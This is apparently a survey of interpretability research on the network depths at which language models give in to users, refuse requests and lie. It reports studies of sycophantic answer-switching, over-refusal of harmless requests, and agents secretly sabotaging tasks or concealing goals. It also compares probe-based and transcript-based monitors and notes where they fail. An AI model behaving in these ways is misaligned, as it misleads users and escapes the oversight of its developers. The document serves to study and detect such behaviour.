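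Users often express doubt without proposing an alternative. When Chen and colleagues had the user say only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", 4 of the top 10 early heads matched those for a stated opinion, and the correlation across heads fell to 0.27. Several of the new heads encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, which would make them similar to the copy-suppressing heads that Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2. Patching shows that the heads contribute to the change of answer, but the evidence for suppression comes from probes and is weaker. The result also covers fewer models, because Gemma-2-9B almost never changed its answer in response to this kind of doubt, which left only 12 usable examples.

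Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of doubt in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using free-form answers to questions about common misconceptions. Their probes separated replies that abandoned a correct answer from replies that kept it, with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15 of Gemma's 34 layers (relative depth 0.44). That figure probably overstates how well the probes detect sycophancy itself, because a reply that gives in often begins with an apology, and a probe could be detecting the apology.

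Steering gives a better comparison between parts of the model. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers that became wrong after the user challenged them.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
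| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Attention heads were the only place where steering along the probe's direction clearly worked better than steering along a random one in both models. MLP probes were nearly as accurate as those on the residual stream, but steering along their directions worked no better than random, so probe accuracy was again a poor guide to where an intervention works. Steering the heads sometimes had only a modest benefit. On MMLU, it lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, about as much as the written instruction did.

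The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's disagreement and the model's apology. Once a model has written "You're right to question me", that sentence is also part of the context and may push the answer further in the same direction.

### Pressure from peers and persuasive text

AI agents that work together can also talk one another out of correct answers. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B arguments from three other models, all supporting the same wrong option. On questions it otherwise answered correctly with high confidence, it switched 75.8% of the time, compared with 44.0% when a user simply insisted on the wrong answer. When the same arguments appeared as the model's own earlier replies, the rate was 97.8%. When one peer argued for the correct answer, the rate fell from 75.8% to 5.3%.

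Peers change the answer at depths close to those for a user's opinion. In the conditions where the logit lens showed a clear switch, the wrong letter overtook the correct one between layers 14 and 17, most often at 17. The peers lowered the correct answer's probability by 0.76 in total. Copying in the state from a run without peers had no effect up to layer 12, but it raised that probability by 0.29 at layer 14 and by 0.67 at layer 16. By layer 18, it restored almost all of the loss. Within this window, patching the attention parts mattered, but patching the MLPs did not.

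The title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human ratings that many researchers blame for sycophancy. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with their assistant versions in four model families under three kinds of pressure. The base model gave in at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which conflicts with the idea that RLHF creates sycophancy. The result also does not fit neatly with Chen and colleagues' finding that opinion heads are stronger after assistant training. But the two studies used very different prompts, and a head can grow stronger while other changes make the whole model more resistant.

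*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar process in the slightly older Llama-3-8B. Before listing four options, the user argued for a wrong one with logic, emotion or claims of credibility. Although the system message told the model to put accuracy above agreement, the model switched to that option in 42.5% of cases where it had been right.

One head in layer 17 of 32 had by far the largest effect. Restoring its normal output raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only its attention weights, without changing what it copied, raised it by 42 points. The head copies the letter of whichever option it attends to, so persuasion works mostly by changing which option that is. Sun and colleagues found equivalent heads in OLMo-2-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-4B, at relative depths of 0.56 to 0.67.

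Heads several layers before layer 17 attend to keywords in the persuasive text and write a signal onto the option tokens. This signal changes which option the layer-17 head selects. Chen and colleagues instead found their opinion signal at the last token. Both findings can be right because attention only reaches backwards. A passage before the options can affect the option tokens, but an opinion after them, as in the two-turn conversations, can only act through later tokens.

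### Does the speaker's authority matter?

Wang and colleagues found that a user's stated expertise hardly changes how often the model agrees. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with self-described beginners 48.7% of the time and with self-described experts 45.8% of the time. The model's internal states for different levels of expertise also largely overlapped, so they concluded that models don't encode expertise. But they looked at layer 32, where the model needs little information beyond what predicts the next token. Expertise could still be readable in much earlier layers.

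In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave models questions from medical licensing exams, followed by a wrong hint attributed to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The student's hint barely changed the answers. The physician's hint cut accuracy from about 60% without a hint to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B.

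Wang and colleagues described skill in general terms, often in a subject unrelated to the question, and in the first person, whereas Joswin and colleagues used recognised titles in the right field and reported the opinion in the third person. The grammatical person may matter a good deal. When Wang and colleagues switched to the third person, agreement in Llama rose from 23.9% for beginners to 35.3% for experts. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar rise, though some other models did not. Their data therefore don't support a general claim that expertise is irrelevant.

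The opinion's position in the prompt also contributes to the difference. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. This effect is too small to explain the whole difference.

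The authority of the hint's source seems to change how strongly the hint acts, but not at which layer. With the physician's hint, the wrong letter permanently overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, layer 28 in Gemma, and layer 29 of 36 (0.81) in Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues saw answer retrieval begin at the same layers in Llama and Gemma.

At these layers, Joswin and colleagues also subtracted the model's state without the physician's hint from its state with the hint. Adding a question's own difference to the run without a hint, which amounts to patching in the hinted state, flipped 63% to 82% of the answers. Adding the average difference over all questions did no better than adding a random vector. They conclude that there is no general direction for trusting authority. But the hinted letter varied from question to question, so averaging would largely cancel the letter-specific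 differences even if a general direction existed at an earlier layer.

### Agreement and praise

Flattery is also sycophantic, but it doesn't seem to share a mechanism with false agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a wrong claim, agreement with a correct claim, and praise, using simple sums and factual questions that the model could answer unaided. They derived a direction for each behaviour from average activations, as Assefa and Cho did for the choice of document.

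In Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical up to about layer 10 but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.52 of the model's depth). The direction for praise was distinct at every depth. Steering along any one of the three directions mainly changed the corresponding behaviour, and the same held in Llama-3.1-8B. Training a model not to flatter may therefore do little to reduce false agreement.

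The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so a direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones would also separate them. The readings also come from completed replies, so they show that the model's state differs after it has agreed with something false, but not that the agreement was settled by layer 25. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not divided sycophantic agreement into subtypes. The different heads for a stated opinion and for "Are you sure?" suggest that such a division would be worthwhile.

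### Is the correct answer formed first?

When the user states an opinion, Wang and colleagues note that the correct letter never builds up a strong lead at any layer. In the readings by Chen and colleagues, the four letters stay level until layer 16, and then the user's letter rises directly. Decoding an earlier layer would therefore give a guess, not the right answer. Several of these studies still describe sycophancy as an override, which suggests that the model works out the correct answer and then replaces it. Halawi and colleagues saw something close to this with false examples, where the middle layers of GPT-J gave better answers than the full model.

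The multiple-choice format may hide the model's answer, because the letter D is only useful once the model has connected it to helium. The model could have identified helium as correct, perhaps at the tokens of that option, without ever writing "D" at the last token. When Halawi and colleagues replaced meaningful labels with "A" and "B", their early readings also fell to chance.

Joswin and colleagues go further and claim that the hint erases the correct answer. They trained probes to detect the correct letter in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint had flipped the answer, probe accuracy in Gemma fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But in the training runs, the correct letter was usually also the letter the model was about to output. A probe that had learned to detect the upcoming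 letter would show the same drop, even if the model still held the correct answer elsewhere.

One of their examples suggests that a model can still have the correct knowledge when a hint changes its answer. Asked to reason step by step about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly derived a low bicarbonate level both with and without the hint, but with the hint it then chose the option that listed a high level.

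*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that models register the error. In twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they responded to right and wrong user opinions, then ranked them again by how differently they responded to true and false statements. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Zeroing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help the model resist a wrong opinion, which is the opposite of what opinion heads do.

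If a user says Sydney is the capital of Australia, however, a model could detect the error without having retrieved the right answer, Canberra. The stable accuracy is also less informative for some models than for others. Qwen3-8B scored 50% both before and after the heads were removed, the score expected from guessing on true-or-false questions.

Results from the simulated peers support the same conclusion. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and reset the 100 features at layer 19 that peer pressure had changed most. This lowered the wrong answer's probability by 21.9 percentage points but raised the correct answer's by only 3.5. Most of the difference went to the other two wrong options, so the wrong answer does not seem to have been masking a fully formed correct answer at that layer.

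When a user states a wrong opinion, the evidence best fits the explanation that the model has some information that the user is wrong but never forms the correct answer at the position where it replies. "Override" better describes what happens after the user asks "Are you sure?", because the model has already written the correct answer in its first reply.

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters answering short questions, often with a single letter. Larger models may be harder to analyse head by head. Pandey found that removing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect at 70 billion parameters, probably because other heads do the same job. Behaviour can also change a lot while the heads stay similar. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but newer training, did so only 3.5%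 of the time. The overlap between the two rankings fell only from 57 of the top 72 heads to 51.

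## Refusal: recognising harm and deciding to decline

A model can represent a user's opinion as wrong and still agree with it. Similarly, a model may answer a request that its activations mark as harmful, and models sometimes refuse requests that their activations mark as harmless. Recognising harm and declining to help are therefore separate events that could happen at different layers.

### From one direction to two

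Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers, and kept the most effective direction, which usually came from around the middle of the network. Refusal in all 13 models largely depended on that direction. Adding it to the activations made models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

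The search selected a middle layer partly because its rules excluded the last fifth of the network. The direction it found separates blatantly harmful instructions from harmless ones, but it could represent harm, refusal or a mixture, because chat models refuse nearly all of the first set and answer nearly all of the second.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, which is the first position that can attend to the whole request, and at the last token of the prompt. Between these two positions are a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and are the same for every request.

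The model's representations of harmful requests it had answered resembled those of other harmful requests at the last instruction token, but those of other answered requests at the last prompt token. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

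Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so it pushed the model towards a negative word even when that meant calling the request harmless.

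A reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction seems to elicit words of refusal, whose meaning depends on the context. They said it is an open question whether models have a deeper concept of declining. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the second one represents a decision.

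There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The term "the refusal direction" therefore describes this shared effect better than it describes the underlying representation.

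### Whose refusal does a layer predict?

Harm and refusal are so strongly correlated that a score for one usually predicts the other. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, addressed this by comparing 15 chat models that often disagreed about what to refuse. For two models A and B, they took only the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC (which many of these papers call AUROC) with which A's harm score picks out A's own refusals among those prompts, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Their statistic is

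$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both scores depend only on the prompt and rank the prompts identically, $\Pi$ is zero. B answered every prompt that A refused, so if A's score has an AUC of 0.7, B's must have 0.3. A positive $\Pi$ means each score follows its own model's behaviour. For comparison, a model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal phrase gave 0.45.

The harm score gave 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token, which supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues proposed. For example, one harmless prompt asks for four synonyms of "happy" that the user "can murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, although its score at the last instruction token flagged the prompt, probably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and only its score at the last prompt token flagged the prompt.

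Mishra and colleagues also computed the statistic layer by layer at the last prompt token. Below a relative depth of 0.3, it was at most 0.01. It began to rise between 0.4 and 0.5, and reached 0.23 to 0.26 above 0.7. So the model's own decision becomes readable from about the middle layers on, and only after the request has ended. But the test can't detect a plan to refuse that all the models share, and part of such a plan could form earlier.

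Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse less when the template tokens are missing, which was one of the original reasons for expecting refusal to form at those tokens. Results from Mishra and colleagues weaken that reason. When they repeated the test with 18 models, the replies mostly became incoherent and compliance did not rise.

### Safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes that a small block of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) checked part of this claim by measuring the similarity between the activations for different requests. In the lower layers, the activations for a normal and a malicious request were as similar as those for two normal requests. From the middle layers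 on, the difference between these two similarities grew steeply and then levelled off. This pattern appeared in every safety-trained model tested.

This kind of comparison uses the whole activation vector, so it can miss a small component that a probe would find. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that simple classifiers could tell malicious inputs from normal ones in early layers. In safety-trained models, the middle layers then produced tokens with a rough emotional tone, which later layers refined. Models without safety training did not show this pattern. One reading is that early layers distinguish the requests and safety training teaches the middle layers to react to the difference.

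The difference therefore becomes large in the middle layers, though it is probably readable well before them. A widening difference does not show that any particular block is necessary. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) also found in *COSMIC* that the position of the largest difference varies between models.

### Recognised at layer 16, answered anyway

Some models save computation by skipping layers for some tokens. Li and Harris (2026) found in *SafeDepth* that skipping layers made these models less safe. In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, gave harmful answers to 8.33% of the harmful prompts, while a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth did so for 41.67%.

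The model seems to recognise harm but sometimes fails to decline. A probe on the last prompt token separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16 (a relative depth of 0.5). Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still read as dangerous at layer 20 but ended in a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then switched a single later layer on or off while the model processed the prompt. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. So a decision can be reversed after layer 16, but few refusals depended on any single later layer. Refusals may be more fragile in a model that already skips layers than in an ordinary one.

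Some layers mattered much more than others. In another run, FlexiDepth's rate of harmful answers was 50.0%. Restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 during prompt processing lowered it to 21.9%. Restoring only layer 23 lowered it to 46.9%, and restoring only layer 32 had no effect. The layers just past the middle seem especially important for turning recognition of harm into refusal, at least in this model.

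In one example, Li and Harris also took the layer-16 state at the last token of a request for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws and copied it into a run that asked how to repair such flaws. The model first said that it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined how to repair the flaws anyway. A random vector of the same size didn't have this effect. Copying the layer-16 state apparently transferred the tendency to decline without the harmful topic, although a single partial refusal is weak evidence.

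### A refusal written in the last layers

Sarvam-30B is a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which 18 of the layers each have 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) investigated why such models refuse less reliably in some languages than in others. At layer 11, counting from 0, the harm direction for English had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with those for five Indian languages. The model represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, although the signal is stronger in English.

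They next compared runs that ended in refusal with those that ended in compliance. Along the harm direction, the two groups were furthest apart at layer 9 (0.47), by 0.95 standard deviations. The full difference between the groups was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer.

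The contrast is probably weaker than it looks from these numbers. The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, so almost any difference between runs would grow. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular. The harm direction comes from the prompt, while the refusal direction comes from the point where the model outputs its verdict, so some of the difference between them may be due to position.

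Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass raised the log-probability of a refusal word, measured with the logit lens, by 1.70 at that layer, 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14. At the output, it lowered the log-probability by 1.31. Kompella and Mahajan describe the signal as fading within about two layers, but by these figures most of it remained at layer 12.

Adding the direction again at every generated token worked much better. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal develops during generation and can't be read from a single pass.

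That is plausible for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. But the single-pass test was nearly bound to fail, because even without steering the refusal word had a log-probability of about −38 at the output, too low to be a realistic next token. In FlexiDepth, prompt processing mattered more than generation. Running all the skipped layers only during prompt processing cut harmful answers from 41.67% to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when they ran only during generation.

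Kompella and Mahajan also varied the layer at which they added the harm direction. Adding it produced refusals in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They infer that the model commits at around layers 11 to 12 (0.58 to 0.63). But if the added vector was the same length at every layer, it was a smaller part of the residual stream at later layers, which would weaken its effect whether or not the model had committed.

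The last layer can still change whether the model refuses. At layer 18, the experts push strongly towards refusing, and the attention part pushes against it almost as strongly. Halving the attention part's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 1 of 35 harmless ones. At layer 11, English and the Indian languages share many of the experts that respond to harm, but at layer 18 they share almost none. This could explain why the model can recognise the same harm in two languages but refuse in only one.

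### Harm without attention

A model doesn't need attention heads to represent harm in this way. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a probe on what its layers add to the residual stream. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with matched wording at an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used only surface features.

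A harm probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B also worked in Falcon-Mamba after the researchers rotated one model's activation space to line up with the other's. On the hardest category of harm, which they had held out of training, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The transferred probe's AUC fell to 0.33 when they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so the two models seem to represent harm in matching ways.

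Bosco and Srinivasan compare parts of a layer more than depths, so their results give little evidence about the depth at which refusal is settled. They did find another case where information can be read from a model but doesn't control its behaviour. In Falcon-Mamba, a quantity called the step size sets how much each token changes the model's running state. Harm could be read from the step size with an AUC of 0.95, but holding it constant left refusal unchanged.

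### Seeing harm and predicting refusal

The results for transformers meet different senses of commitment, and some concern harm while others concern the decision to refuse.

| Finding | Model (layers) | Relative depth | Sense of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe recognises harmful requests | Llama-3-8B (32) | 0.50 | Readable, but only for harm |
| A score begins to follow the model's own refusals | 15 chat models | 0.4–0.5 | Readable, for refusal |
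| A copied state causes a partial refusal | Llama-3-8B (32) | 0.50 | Transferable, in one example |
| The largest pushes for and against a refusal word occur | Sarvam-30B (19) | 0.95 | Output-ready |
| Changing one layer's contribution can reverse the outcome | Llama-3-8B, Sarvam-30B | Above 0.5, up to the last layer | Not yet final |

A monitor that only has to detect openly harmful requests can read a middle layer or an earlier one. On prompts like those used for training, all the activation monitors that Mishra and colleagues tested had an AUC of at least 0.998. Disguised requests are much harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues proposed a monitor called Latent Guard, which compares the state at the last instruction token with typical harmful and harmless states. They reported that it was 75% accurate on persuasively worded harmful prompts in Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained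 to classify requests, was 17.8% accurate on the same prompts.

Mishra and colleagues got a less favourable result with 2,248 reworded prompts. Latent Guard's median AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for a classifier that uses only words and word pairs, and Llama Guard 3 outperformed Latent Guard in all 15 models. When its threshold was set to give as many false alarms as the models' own refusals did, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

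Reading the last prompt token instead raised the share caught to 44%. But the monitor's score there mostly reflects the model's decision whether to refuse, so it tends to miss requests that the model is fully willing to answer. Part of the gain also came from counting refusals by searching replies for set phrases. An audit of 135 replies that contained none of those phrases, all to harmful prompts, found that only 13 gave harmful help. With this type of score, no layer at either position was both independent of the model's decision and better than the model's own refusals at catching harm.

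Predicting refusal requires a later measurement, at the last prompt token and past the middle of the network, and a subsequent layer can still reverse the outcome. Training might narrow the gap between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harm and refusal directions together, so that the model refuses more reliably when it recognises harm. An early harm score should then predict refusal better, but would be less useful as an independent check on the model.

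## Deception: what probes read at different depths

Deception is harder to see in a model's reply than refusal, because a lie can use the same words as an honest answer. Researchers also call several different behaviors deception: stating a falsehood because the prompt says to, arguing for a wrong answer on request, hiding knowledge or abilities, and concealing a goal that the model is pursuing. These behaviors probably overlap somewhat, since Pandey found heads that respond both to users' wrong opinions and to false statements. But they may not share one representation, so a probe that detects one at some layer might miss another.

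### What the training labels teach a probe

Behaviour can look deceptive without a deceptive mechanism behind it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade, but without any aim to mislead. Shkolnikov looks instead for a model that favours a false answer more when it brings an advantage. For example, such a model would be more likely to deny a trade that happened, which protects the profit, than to confess to one that never happened, which gains nothing.

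Probe studies mostly use simpler labels, and a probe learns whatever best separates the two labelled groups. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that trains a probe on simple factual statements. Each statement appears twice, once with a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once with a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" without the rest of the sentence. It therefore has to learn the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations. The probe also flags fiction and role play that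 deceive nobody.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of this probe, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, facts, tokens and layer. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. But in Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42 (relative depths of 0.48 to 0.74), so the result shows that the exact layer matters little within that range, and early layers could still be much worse.

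They also wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original probe's AUC averaged 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the test results. But part of the gain is real. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The 16 probes' scores fell into four clusters, so the model probably doesn't represent each type of deception separately.

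The largest gain came on a dataset that puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know. The original probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and the original probe flags its truthful answer to a question about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The researchers suggest that this probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

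### Where accuracy peaks

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six Qwen-based models write arguments for right and wrong answers to MMLU questions, then trained a probe at each layer on the final token. The probes' accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. Probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. Probes reached 70–80% accuracy on models with at least 7 billion parameters and exceeded 90% on the larger reasoning model.

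Part of the trend with size may come from the arguments themselves. An evaluator judged that 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses were deceptive as instructed, versus 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If a small model argues only weakly for a wrong answer, its two groups of arguments differ less. The researchers filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

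Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions carry the information. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one, so erasing one direction would leave most of the information in place. Each direction is unlikely to represent a separate kind of deception, because a bad argument can differ from a good one in its facts, confidence and wording, and each difference could support several directions.

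In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. The prompt told the model to be honest, told it to deceive, or did neither. Probes trained separately for each kind of prompt predicted the instructed answer best near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (relative depth 0.44) and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (0.5). On a harder set, which included statements joined by "and" or "or", the best layer in Llama was 16.

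The probes were predicting the model's answer, "True" or "False", not whether it was lying, so these depths are not necessarily where instructed lying is most readable. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe that detects whether Tokyo is in Japan can therefore predict the false answer by reversing its output, even at a layer where the instruction to lie has had no effect. The peak also came at about the same layer with all three prompts, as it would if the probes were detecting whether the statement was true.

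In a second measurement, which concerns the instruction more directly, Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's average features under each prompt. In Llama, the features for the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those for the honest and neutral prompts stayed close. But words like "dishonest" and "incorrectly" in the prompt would shift the features whether or not the model was about to lie.

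A better comparison would use one deceptive prompt and separate the runs in which the model lied from those in which it didn't. Several models would produce plenty of both. When told to deceive, Llama-3.1-8B judged only 10% of simple statements correctly, but Llama-3.1-70B judged 60% correctly and Mistral-7B 92%.

### When a probe scores below chance

Probes don't perform best at two-thirds depth for every kind of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on direct lies and tested them on four other kinds, at relative depths of 0.20 and 0.66 in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUCs for an ordinary linear probe and for a "ceiling" probe, which they trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half.

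| Kind of lie | Linear probe, 0.20 | Linear probe, 0.66 | Ceiling, 0.20 | Ceiling, 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

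The deeper layer worked better for the first two kinds of lie and much worse for the third. The ceiling probes did about equally well at both depths. This suggests that the information is present at both, and that depth mainly affects whether a direction learned from one kind of lie works on another. The comparison is imperfect because the ceiling probes read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, and they may have learned cues specific to each dataset.

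Most of the probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.12 and 0.16 on denials of hazardous knowledge, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe with an AUC of 0.14 scores a random lie above a random honest reply only 14% of the time, so it distinguishes the two but ranks them backwards. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.86, but it would also lower the AUC for false identities from 0.76 to 0.24. A developer doesn't know in advance which kind of lie the model will tell, and so can't know whether to reverse the scores.

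The researchers conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the false denials resemble refusals, while the honest replies admit to knowing how to do something harmful. A probe that scores cautious replies as more honest would then rank the false denials above the honest replies.

Training on a mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions didn't help much. Each type alone gave the best result on some dataset, but the mixture never did. However, that experiment used only 1,000 examples from the collection of lies, and a much larger and more varied training set has since worked far better.

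### Sabotage and hidden goals in larger models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, without trying to establish intent. The lies in the training data are evident from the transcript or from common knowledge, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used.

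Their probes read six layers, at relative depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. Two simple designs fit a separate probe at each layer and average the scores, while two more complex ones take all the layers and many tokens as input together. The simple designs drop any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or higher; guessing would give a loss of 0.69. No layer's loss exceeded 0.51, so the probes could learn to recognise these falsehoods at all six depths.

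To test the probes on sabotage, the researchers gave agents an ordinary task and told some of them to carry out a hidden second task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The strongest probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of simulated sabotage tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. The advantage was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In Qwen3.5-397B, one of the complex probe designs caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on another model, Kimi K3.

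These results extend to models far larger than 70 billion parameters, a size few of the other studies cover. Combining layers and tokens mattered most when the agent was Kimi K3 itself. In that case, the complex designs scored 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes.

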